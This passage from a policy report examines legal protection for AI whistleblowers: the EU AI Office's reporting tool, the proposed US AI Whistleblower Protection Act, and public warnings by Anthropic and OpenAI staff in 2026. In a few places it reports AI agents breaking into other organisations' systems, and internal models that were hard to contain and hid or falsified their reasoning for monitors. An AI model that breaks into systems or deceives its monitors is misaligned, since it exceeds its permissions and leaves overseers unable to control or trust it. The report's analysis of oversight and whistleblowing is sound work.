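These deadlines are too long for some emergencies. If an OpenAI employee had reported the agents' behaviour through the tool on 31 May 2026, about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the AI Office could have waited until late August to give feedback and still met its normal deadline. It might have acted sooner, but it did not yet have its full enforcement powers.

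In *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) welcomes the office's tool as the world's first official channel designed for AI insiders. It reports that only three staff members receive the reports and that the office needs a whistleblower's consent to share her identity with third parties. AIWI helped draft the tool's policies, so its praise is not entirely independent, and it acknowledges that it cannot check how well the protections work in practice.

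One insider at a frontier company told AIWI that a dedicated channel would be valuable if staff could feel certain they were allowed to use it. Users of the Commission's whistleblower tool could not have that certainty for its first eight months. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that the law did not yet protect users who broke an NDA to report a breach of the AI Act. AIWI argued that the directive already applied because the Act was a product-safety law, but an insider would have been taking a risk by relying on that argument.

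Since August 2026, people who report breaches to the AI Office have had the same protection under the directive as those who report to a national authority. But the office's reporting tool is also open to reports about activities that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust, whether or not they break the Act. Someone who reports a dangerous activity she knows is lawful could therefore use the tool correctly and still lack legal protection.

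It is also not certain that an insider may go public if the AI Office does not respond. Article 15 lets her do so after a failed external report, but the directive defines external reports as reports to national authorities. A court might well treat the AI Office like a national authority, since the directive says people who report to EU bodies qualify "under the same conditions". An insider who may later want to contact a journalist would be safer if she also reported to a national authority.

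The Commission also runs a complaint tool, which insiders could easily confuse with the whistleblower tool. The complaint tool requires people to identify themselves, and they cannot use it for complaints about the main duties of general-purpose model providers. The whistleblower tool is the appropriate one for an employee worried about a frontier model's safeguards.

### What the AI Office can do with a report

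The AI Office gained its power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, the same day that the directive began to cover the AI Act. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and require a company to reduce risks. In serious cases, it can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

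The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million. California's SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation.

The AI Office can thus do more than California's Attorney General about the tester's report. The Attorney General could punish her company for misleading the public about its tests. If the AI Office found that the company's safeguards breached the Act, it could also make the company improve them.

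The July amendments gave EU officials new powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. Officials can now enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to keep its documents. These powers apply to the finished systems and don't cover the separate duties for the underlying models. They also don't let officials search offices outside the EU, such as one in San Francisco.

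It is hard to predict how forcefully the office will use its powers. It prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", in which it asks a company to clarify and resolve problems. These may fix a problem quickly, but the insider who reported it may see no sign that her report had any effect. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, so a report about an older model may come too early for enforcement.

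The AI Office has more than 125 staff, according to the European Commission, and 60 independent experts advise it and the national authorities. It should therefore understand a technical report better than most regulators would. But by early December 2026 it had held its new powers for only four months.

There appear to be no public figures on how many people have used the tool or how many investigations have followed. Under the directive, member states that centrally collect statistics on reports to national authorities must send them to the Commission every year, including the number of investigations and their outcomes. This requirement does not cover reports made directly to the AI Office, so even complete national statistics would not show whether insiders trust the tool.

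### Uneven protection across the EU

A directive sets goals that each member state must meet through its own law. An employee generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private employer, so the tester in Paris would rely mainly on French law. If that law is badly written, she may have to argue that the courts should interpret it in line with the directive.

Member states had until December 2021 to pass laws implementing the directive. Koivula and Koch report that all of them had done so by July 2025, but that in 2024 the Commission found shortcomings in several countries, including in the subjects covered and the measures against retaliation. They also warn that some countries might be slow to add breaches of the AI Act to the subjects their laws cover. Article 87 applies throughout the EU, but an outdated list in national law could still give an employer grounds to dispute a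 whistleblower's protection.

Koivula and Koch write that countries have also implemented the option of going public differently, often with restrictions that make it a last resort. An insider therefore cannot safely rely on Article 15 without checking the national law that governs her employment.

Several American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, but the country had not yet designated an official recipient for disclosures about AI when Koivula and Koch wrote their guide. Insiders could report to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, a general office for whistleblowers' reports.

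### What an employee in San Francisco gets

Many of the people who know most about frontier models work in California under American contracts. They can use the AI Office's tool, but AIWI says the EU does not protect them from retaliation. Protection depends on which law governs the working relationship, not on the employee's nationality. Koivula and Koch write that someone working outside the EU on an EU contract is covered, as is someone based in the EU on a foreign contract.

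Two colleagues, one in Paris and one in San Francisco, could therefore send the AI Office the same test result and face very different risks. If the company fired the Paris tester, it would have to prove that the dismissal was justified. The San Francisco tester would have to look for protection in American law, which was not written with reports to EU regulators in mind.

SB 53 would not cover her report because the AI Office is neither California's Attorney General nor a federal authority. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects reports about breaches of American laws and rules, so reporting a breach of the AI Act alone would not qualify. The federal immunity for trade secrets covers confidential disclosures to federal, state or local officials, but not to the AI Office's staff. If she sent the office a confidential file, her employer might be able to sue her.

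AIWI suggests that some American insiders could gain protection through the SEC if their evidence shows that a company materially misled its shareholders. They would need to follow the SEC's separate procedure. Haugen's lawyers took a similar approach, but it would not help an employee whose evidence has nothing to do with investors.

The tool still gives her an anonymous way to reach specialists who can order changes to a model sold in Europe, which American channels mostly don't offer. The AI Office has authority over American companies that offer their models in Europe, even when their staff and computers are in California. If it demanded the company's test results after her tip, it might not need any documents from her.

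Her main protection would be that the company did not know who had reported it, which would be of limited use if only a few people had seen the results. She could reduce the risk by asking a lawyer first, leaving out confidential files and reporting any breach of American law to the Attorney General as well.

Article 15 of the EU whistleblower directive would not protect an AI employee in California who went to a journalist, even if the danger was imminent and the AI Office had ignored her report for six months. She would be in much the same position as the Boeing auditors after they spoke to the *Post-Intelligencer*. A colleague on a French contract could give the same reporter the same test results and have a defence against both dismissal and a lawsuit.

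## Proposed US federal protection for AI whistleblowers

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would protect an employee who reported a dangerous AI model to the government, even if her company had broken no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored a companion bill in the House (Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Neither version appeared to have passed by early December 2026. Like SB 53, the bill would not protect an insider who went to a journalist.

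### What an insider could report

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers two subjects, one of which is an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. For example, an engineer who noticed that outsiders could copy a new model's weights could report it before anyone copied them.

An "AI violation" is either of two things:

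- a violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or committed in the course of it
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

In both cases the insider needs only a reasonable belief that the problem exists. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and it isn't limited to frontier developers. It could therefore protect a contractor who tests models, whom SB 53 excludes, or a nurse whose hospital ignored a dangerous fault in its diagnostic AI.

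### Dangers that break no law

The bill's phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage.

The federal bill would help the tester in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case. She expects cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but the damage may be too small for SB 53 to apply. Under the federal bill, she could argue that the danger is substantial because people depend on that infrastructure, and specific because her tests show what the model will do. A general fear that AI is becoming too powerful would still not qualify.

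However, she would also have to show a reasonable belief that her company had failed to respond appropriately. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a set of proposed amendments, that no other federal whistleblower law contains this condition. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so an employer could point to almost any action it had taken. The tester's company did add safeguards, though its own staff considered them easy to defeat.

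Gitau and his co-authors warn that an insider would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. That slightly overstates her burden, since a reasonable belief would be enough on both points. The clause's wording also creates a timing problem. An employee who discovers a danger and reports it the same day has given her company no chance to respond, so there may not yet be a failure for her to report. A court might read the clause generously, but the earliest warnings, which are often the most useful, would have the least certain protection.

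The first part of the definition covers only federal law, which leaves a different gap. If a company broke the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to follow, an employee who reported this would have to rely on California's protections, unless the same conduct also broke a federal law or left a serious danger unaddressed.

### Who could receive the report

The bill would protect reports to the Attorney General, to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" and to any member or committee of Congress. Naming Congress would remove the doubt in SB 53 about whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The bill would also protect an insider who reports to her supervisor, or to a colleague she reasonably believes can investigate or deal with the problem.

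The bill's wording closely follows the Sarbanes-Oxley clause under which the Boeing auditors lost their case, but where Sarbanes-Oxley refers to a "federal" agency, the bill omits that word. A state agency might therefore qualify. A lawyer could argue that the EU's AI Office does too, though a court might well assume that Congress meant American agencies.

A worker who goes to a newspaper could not make that argument. After the Tides ruling, courts would probably treat the omission of journalists from the list as deliberate. Grassley's bill would therefore give AI workers the same danger standard as federal employees, but not the protection that federal employees can have when they go to the press.

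The bill also does not require officials to keep a whistleblower's name confidential, and if she complains of retaliation, her employer must receive notice of the complaint.

### From dismissal to a federal court

Suppose the company fires the tester on 1 March 2027 for sending her results to a senator. She would first file a complaint with the Department of Labor, whose Occupational Safety and Health Administration handled the Boeing auditors' complaint. If she filed on 15 March and the department had not issued a final decision by 11 September, 180 days later, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury, unless she had caused the delay in bad faith.

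She would have to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. If she won, the remedies would include:

- her old job, with the seniority she would have had
- twice her lost pay, with interest
- compensation for other losses, including her legal costs

The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* praises the bill for allowing at least three years to bring a claim, which would let people find new work before suing. That deadline applies only to the court case. The bill adopts the aviation whistleblower law's procedure for the initial complaint, which gives workers 90 days to file. An employee who relied on the longer deadline could miss the shorter one and lose her right to sue.

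The bill would also prevent employers from using a contract to remove these rights or to force an insider into private arbitration first. An agreement like the one Sarah Wynn-Williams signed with Facebook could not keep a retaliation claim under this law out of court. The bill would not have helped her publish a memoir, because the public is not on its list of recipients for protected disclosures.

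The outcome is less clear if the company sues over its trade secrets. The existing federal immunity covers confidential reports of a suspected violation of law. The bill calls a poor response to a danger an "AI violation", but that does not make the response illegal, so the immunity may not apply. The tester could argue that the lawsuit was retaliation, or that the company was using her contract to override her rights. She would have a stronger defence if Congress explicitly extended the immunity to such reports.

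The bill offers no financial reward for reporting. It also gives no agency new powers over AI, so an official who receives a protected warning about a danger that breaks no law could be unable to act on it.

### The attempt to use the defence bill

In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed an amendment that would add almost the same protections to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military policy bill. Congress regards this bill as essential, so senators often try to attach other proposals to it. In August, Sayidali and colleagues called the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

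They also wrote that the defence version strengthened the protections by adding contractors. But the original bill already covered independent contractors, so the change may be smaller than it sounds.

Submitting an amendment doesn't guarantee a debate. The Congressional Record (2026) for 23 June contains many amendments to the Senate's defence bill, S. 4784, on subjects from quantum sensors to Ukrainian children. The Senate ordered them "to lie on the table", which means senators could take them up later but had not agreed to them.

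By mid-October, the House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. As of early December, the whistleblower amendment did not appear to have become law. Negotiators from the two chambers could still include it in a final text before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills expire and must be reintroduced.

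### Whistleblower terms in other federal bills

Obernolte also wrote a much larger proposal with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). This discussion draft has its own section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. Sayidali and colleagues support it more cautiously than Grassley's bill, saying it follows best practice "to an extent".

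Its other sections could matter just as much to insiders, because they would create federal rules that a company could break. Large frontier developers would have to hire licensed auditors, who would review their safety work twice a year and could demand unredacted records. An employee who knew her company was hiding test results from the auditors could report a clear violation of federal law.

The draft also defines a "critical safety incident" more broadly than SB 53 does. Loss of control of a model would count even if nobody died or was injured. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk, however, uses thresholds close to those in SB 53.

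In return, the draft would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This could include California rules whose violations an insider can now report. The draft's own transparency rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

A narrower bill would protect current and former employees who report violations of consumer protection or antitrust law to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and would create incentives for them to come forward. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced it on 9 October.

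The FTC bill would suit the tester if she wanted to report that her company had misled customers about its safety tests. If the company had been honest about the danger, the bill would not help her report it. She would need Grassley's bill, which covers dangers that break no law but offers no reward.

Three other proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, address a gap in Grassley's bill. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported in December 2026 that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, but if one passed, an insider could take evidence of a serious danger to an agency with the power to stop a release.

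### Amendments to fit the AI industry

Gitau and his co-authors published their amendments on 15 July 2026 for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. They want Congress to pass the bill, preferably with changes. The amendments would remove the "appropriately respond" condition, extend the bill to violations of state AI laws, and protect people who refuse orders they reasonably believe are illegal.

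The bill would award an employee double their lost pay but does not say whether that includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. For an engineer out of work for a year, double pay would be about $1.1 million if a court counted equity, or $480,000 to $620,000 if not. Courts have often considered lost equity speculative, and one California decision held that stock options are not wages. The proposed amendments would explicitly include equity.

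Some outside evaluators work for independent organisations that test a company's models under a partnership, without being paid by the company. If such an evaluator reported a danger, the bill would stop her employer from firing her, but it would not stop the AI company from cutting off her access to its models. The amendments would protect anyone who has access to a private AI system under a written agreement.

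Early Sarbanes-Oxley cases suggest that such definitions matter. According to Grassley and another senator, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary rather than the public company itself. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act.

The amendments would also ban agreements that discourage protected reports, following the SEC rule that OpenAI's insiders relied on in 2024. Under the current bill, a company could not enforce an NDA against someone who had made a protected report, but it could still discourage reports by asking every new employee to sign an NDA.

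Foreign workers who lose their jobs can also lose the right to live in the United States. Under the proposal, withdrawing an employee's visa petition because she made a report would count as retaliation. She could stay and work for up to two years, or longer if her case was still pending.

Another amendment would have courts presume retaliation when a company fires someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the company shows otherwise. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Under the amendment, OpenAI would have had to prove its account if her objections had qualified for protection.

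Finally, the amendments would add penalties of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each act of retaliation. A company with $5 billion in revenue could owe up to $50 million per act, whereas California's civil penalty is at most $10,000. Managers who deliberately retaliated could go to prison. These penalties would give companies a strong reason to comply, but also to oppose the bill.

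### Should the law protect going to the public?

The most ambitious amendment would protect insiders who go public, including through the press, if any one of three conditions is met:

- The insider has already reported inside or outside the company, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable period.
- She reasonably believes there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
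- She reasonably believes that a report would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

The amendment would not cover classified information. It resembles Article 15 of the EU directive but is more generous in two respects. An unsuccessful internal report would be enough, whereas the directive requires an unsuccessful report to an authority, and the danger would not have to come from a breach of the law.

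Suppose the tester warned her managers on 1 March 2027 and they released the model in April with the weak safeguards. If she gave her results to a reporter in June, she could argue that three months was a reasonable period and that the safeguards were not adequate action. The Boeing auditors could have made a similar argument under such a rule, since they complained to managers for months before either spoke to the press.

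Gitau and colleagues argue that the current bill makes insiders choose between using official channels that may not work and going public with no protection. They also present the amendment as an alternative to heavier regulation, reasoning that companies could innovate freely if insiders could quickly alert the public to a danger.

Opponents could reply that publication is irreversible. Officials can check a report to a regulator for honest mistakes before anyone outside the government sees it, but if a newspaper publishes an insider's mistake, the company may lose customers and trade secrets before it can correct her. The proposal would protect her in both cases as long as her belief was reasonable.

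The exclusion for classified information would not solve the security problem either. A private company's test results may show how to defeat a model's safeguards or use the model to plan an attack, but the government may never have classified them. The EU protects only disclosures that are necessary to reveal a breach. The proposed American rule has no such limit, and adding one would make it much easier to defend.

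The exception could also become the normal route. Reporting dangers that break no law will often be futile if no agency has the power to act on them, so many insiders could immediately claim to meet the third condition. Supporters could answer that the public most needs to know about a danger when no agency can act on it. But lawmakers who want insiders to try official channels first would have good reason to create a regulator with power over such dangers before they protect disclosures to the press.

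The vague wording could also hurt insiders. A jury might not decide what "adequate action" and "a reasonable period" mean until years after the article appeared, so an employee who trusted the rule could still lose her case.

Even those who made the proposal seem unsure about its prospects. They acknowledge that it would be unprecedented in the United States, and two of them, Ganz and Koch, advised American legislators against the idea in their guide to AI whistleblowing law. In August, Ganz, Koch and Sayidali named three gaps that Congress should close: restrictive NDAs, unpaid outside testers and equity. They did not mention public disclosure. This may be politically sensible, since the bill could lose existing support if they demanded press protection.

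A narrower rule would have a better chance of passing. Congress could protect public warnings only when the danger was imminent and the insider revealed no more than necessary. This would cover an employee who learned on Friday that her company would release a dangerous model's weights on Monday. It would not help an employee whom a regulator had ignored for a year, but it would avoid most objections about premature leaks.

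### Why the bill has not moved

Procedure may be part of the reason the proposal has made so little progress despite having supporters in both parties. The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, but Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he could not schedule a vote on his own bill. The defence amendment offered a way around this, but it had to compete with many other amendments.

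The bill also has to compete with other AI proposals for lawmakers' attention. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens in the two chambers by September. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but warned that progress might be slow.

Some of those proposals could enact the whistleblower terms, but the proposals are themselves disputed. House Democrats rejected the Great American AI Act draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer groups also opposed it. In December 2025, a coalition of whistleblower groups had urged Congress to pass Grassley's bill but opposed any federal override of state AI laws. A lawmaker who agrees with the coalition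 on both points could support the whistleblower protections but vote against a package that contains them.

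## Warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI staff in autumn 2026

While the AI Whistleblower Protection Act awaited a vote, insiders made their fears about Anthropic and OpenAI public. On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in signed posts on X. On 24 November, the news site Axios published warnings from more than two dozen unnamed people. Coxon's posts led to promises of legislation within a day and a city council hearing within a month. By early December, no authority appeared to have announced any action in response to the Axios report.

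### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic staff understood the danger but believed they had to build superintelligence before less responsible rivals did. He also wrote that executives toned down their language for the press and admitted their fears in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

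Coxon thought the two companies' safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, and that private companies should not be making these decisions alone. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not accuse either company of faking that work.

The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) put the first post at 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as a well-known OpenAI resignation drew in 2024. The number of readers was probably smaller, because one person can view a post several times. Coxon also gave *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive interview, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, so even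 this signed disclosure relied partly on a newspaper.

Support from inside Anthropic helped the posts spread. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on making AI do what people intend, known as alignment, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most worried.

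Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before his first equity there would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, had risked equity he had already earned at OpenAI. Coxon still held a stake in OpenAI.

Anthropic first responded on 9 September by referring CNN to a follow-up post by Hubinger. He wrote that Anthropic, in its own Risk Report, saw little chance of present-day AI gaining such power, according to Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. A spokesperson also told reporters that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

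Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September about pacing the development of AI, and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also said development needed to slow down. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, but paddo notes that Amodei's essay ruled out halting training.

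### What officials said and what they did

Senator Bernie Sanders announced on 9 September that he would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The same day, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, called for a special session of Congress. By 11 September, dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

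Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) describes a broader reaction than earlier warnings from AI staff had received. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican committee chair, said he was working with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risks. Thune had said in July that he had been working on the legislation "for quite a while", so Coxon's posts may have sped it up but did not start it. Representative Ted Lieu also took the opportunity to promote his existing bill, which would require a "kill switch" in AI systems.

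All of these were calls for action. The House had four working days left before the November election, and its Republican leaders gave no sign of planning a broad AI bill. Many Democrats spoke of acting in 2027 if they won control. Sanders also arranged a briefing for senators the following week, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), but a briefing does not bind AI companies. ABC News reports that President Trump signed an agreement with AI companies in late September, but its steps were voluntary and largely let the companies police themselves.

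The New York City Council appears to have been the first public body to use legal powers after Coxon's posts. It held a hearing on 5 October, 27 days after the posts, with all 51 members invited. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coxon testified voluntarily, while Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified under subpoena. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send staff after the council's speaker, Julie Menin, warned that she might subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). SpaceX's AI unit stayed away despite a subpoena, and Menin planned to take it to court.

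Coxon deserves only part of the credit for the hearing. Menin asked him to appear, which suggests his warning influenced her plans, but the hearing also followed several incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, including federal agencies' systems. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, reports that Menin invited other current and former employees to come forward, on the record or confidentially.

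The council was considering ten AI bills. One, which Menin sponsored, would give whistleblowers a share of any fines companies paid because of their reports. The hearing gathered evidence for these proposals but made no new rule.

### The Axios report of 24 November

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), sources told Axios that both companies had internal models far more powerful than anything they had released. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

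Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also debated whether the companies should keep their strongest models for internal use only. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

Both companies replied in the article, and neither disputed that staff were worried. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

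| | Coxon's posts | The Axios report |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 8 September 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
| First company response | 9 September, from Anthropic | 24 November, from both companies |
| First known use of official powers | 5 October, New York City Council hearing | None announced by early December |
| Who knew the sources' names | Everyone | Axios |

The last comparison of dates is a little unfair to the Axios sources, who had waited only 11 days by 5 December. At the same point in September, the public response to Coxon still consisted mostly of statements. But the council could question Coxon publicly because it knew who he was, and more time will not let it do the same with anonymous sources.

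### Could these have been protected reports?

No American law or bill that protects AI workers who report dangers lists X or Axios as a recipient. It is less clear whether the same warnings would have qualified for protection if the insiders had sent them to an official.

If Coxon had sent his text to California's Attorney General while he still worked at Anthropic, instead of posting it, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code would have protected him only if he had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken a law. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried instead that the pressure to race would make it cut corners in future.

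SB 53 would have fit slightly better, because it does not always require a breach and human extinction would exceed its threshold of 50 deaths. But the danger must be "specific and substantial", and Coxon did not identify a model or explain how it would escape control. Anthropic could also have pointed to its August Risk Report, which rated the risk of its models causing a catastrophe as low, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. A pretraining researcher also might well not count as a covered employee.

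Senator Grassley's bill would remove the last of these obstacles, but Coxon would still need reasonable grounds to believe that the danger was specific and that Anthropic had failed to respond appropriately.

His one claim to the New York council that an official could check was that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and staff no longer review it very carefully. If a company's published safety framework promised such a review, neglecting it would breach SB 53, and any employee could report that under section 1102.5. The section also protects testimony about lawbreaking to a public body holding a hearing, though it is unclear whether a council in another state qualifies.

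The Axios sources had more to report. A safety tester who watched a model evade her controls could name the model, describe what it did and explain what it might do next, which is much closer to what SB 53 requires. If her company had meanwhile told the public that the model was under control, she might also be able to report a misleading statement.

Anthropic's staff had another option by then. The company had listed its shares on Nasdaq, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected them if they told the SEC that it was deceiving investors. But they could hardly complain that Anthropic had hidden the general danger, because its filing for the listing warned of "existential risks to humanity", according to The Straits Times. They would need a narrower complaint, such as that a failed test contradicted a statement to shareholders.

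No listed recipient could do much with a fear that executives will choose profits over safety, or with an estimate that humanity has a one in ten chance of dying out. An insider who mainly wants to share such a judgement has good reason to address the public, because she is trying to change opinions and has no breach to prove.

She may also need less protection than someone who discloses test results. A person can call a company reckless without revealing a secret, provided no contract bars criticism. Hubinger and Marks did so under their own names and kept their jobs, at least at first. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) explains that top researchers have great leverage over their employers because they are so scarce, and that many discuss the industry freely on X. Less sought-after staff have less leverage, and employers' tolerance has limits. On 1 October, OpenAI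 dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

### What a journalist can promise a source

An insider who wants to stay anonymous has to agree on terms with the reporter before revealing anything. She might speak "on background", which usually means that the reporter may publish the information but describe her only in general terms. Axios called its sources "familiar with the internal debates", which could describe an engineer, an executive or someone who knows one. Reporters use these labels differently, so the insider should ask what will appear in print and whether an editor will learn her name.

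A reporter's promise not to name a source can be legally binding. In 1982 Dan Cohen, who worked for a political campaign in Minnesota, gave reporters court records about a rival candidate after they promised not to name him. Their editors named him anyway, and he lost his job. The Supreme Court ruled in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) that the First Amendment did not protect the newspapers from his claim, and he eventually won $200,000. An AI researcher could lose far more than that in equity, and damages would not restore her anonymity.

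But the reporter's promise does not bind a court. If a company sues over a leak, it can ask a judge to order the reporter to name her source. Most states have some form of "shield law" that lets journalists refuse. California's is in both the state constitution and section 1070 of the Evidence Code. Under it, a judge cannot hold a journalist in contempt, which could mean jail or a fine, for refusing to reveal a source or unpublished material gathered for a story.

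The shield prevents punishment for contempt, but a news organisation that is being sued may face other penalties for withholding evidence. A criminal defendant can sometimes overcome the shield by showing that the information is important to a fair defence.

*O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006) is the California case closest to an AI leak. Someone had given two news websites details of an unreleased Apple product. Apple sued the unknown leakers over its trade secrets and tried to identify them through the sites' operators and one site's email provider. A California appeals court blocked both attempts, ruling that the state's shield law covers online news sites and that a federal privacy law barred the email provider from handing over the messages. An AI company that wanted the names of Axios's sources would face the same obstacles in a California court.

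Federal law is weaker because Congress has never passed a shield law, and in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) the Supreme Court refused to excuse reporters from testifying to grand juries about their sources. In 2005 Judith Miller of *The New York Times* spent 85 days in jail before her source released her from her promise of confidentiality. The House passed a federal shield bill, the PRESS Act, in January 2024, but the Senate did not. The next year the Justice Department withdrew a policy that had sharply limited its use of subpoenas against journalists in leak investigations.

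This gap could affect an AI insider because stealing trade secrets can be a federal crime, and companies can also sue over them in federal court. California's shield law does not automatically apply in federal court. Federal judges in the state give reporters some protection in civil cases, but they weigh it against the other side's need for the information. A source therefore cannot know in advance how strong her reporter's legal position will be. The AI Office's reporting tool avoids part of this problem because an insider can use it without giving her name.

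### The traces that company systems keep

A shield law does not stop a company from searching its own computers. Boeing identified its two auditors through their work email, without the reporter's help. In the Apple case, the judges thought the company should have done more to question its own employees before pursuing journalists.

Systems can record who opened, downloaded or printed a file, which may reduce thousands of suspects to a handful. In 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency, mailed a classified document to the news site *The Intercept*. A reporter showed a copy to officials to check that it was real. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the document, and only Winner had been in email contact with the site from her work computer. She went to prison. The penalties for leaking government secrets are much harsher than those most AI staff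 would face, but a company can search its records in the same way.

A company can also give each team a slightly different version of a memo and see which wording appears in the press. Even a conversation in person can expose a source if she mentions a test that only five people saw. A responsible reporter will also ask the company for comment before publishing, so the company learns what has leaked while the records are still recent.

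Reporters can reduce these risks by describing documents instead of printing them and by leaving out details that few people know. Axios also had more than two dozen sources, so no single person was the obvious origin of any claim. But readers often need the omitted details to judge whether a warning is true.

### Too vague, too alarming or impossible to check

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, criticises the September warnings for being imprecise. He uses a standard formula for risk:

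R = H × E × V

H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable that is. The warnings describe an enormous exposure, since every human life is at stake. But they identify the hazard only as "AI", which Benthall considers far too loose a term for a discussion of extinction. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon never explained what people were supposed to do.

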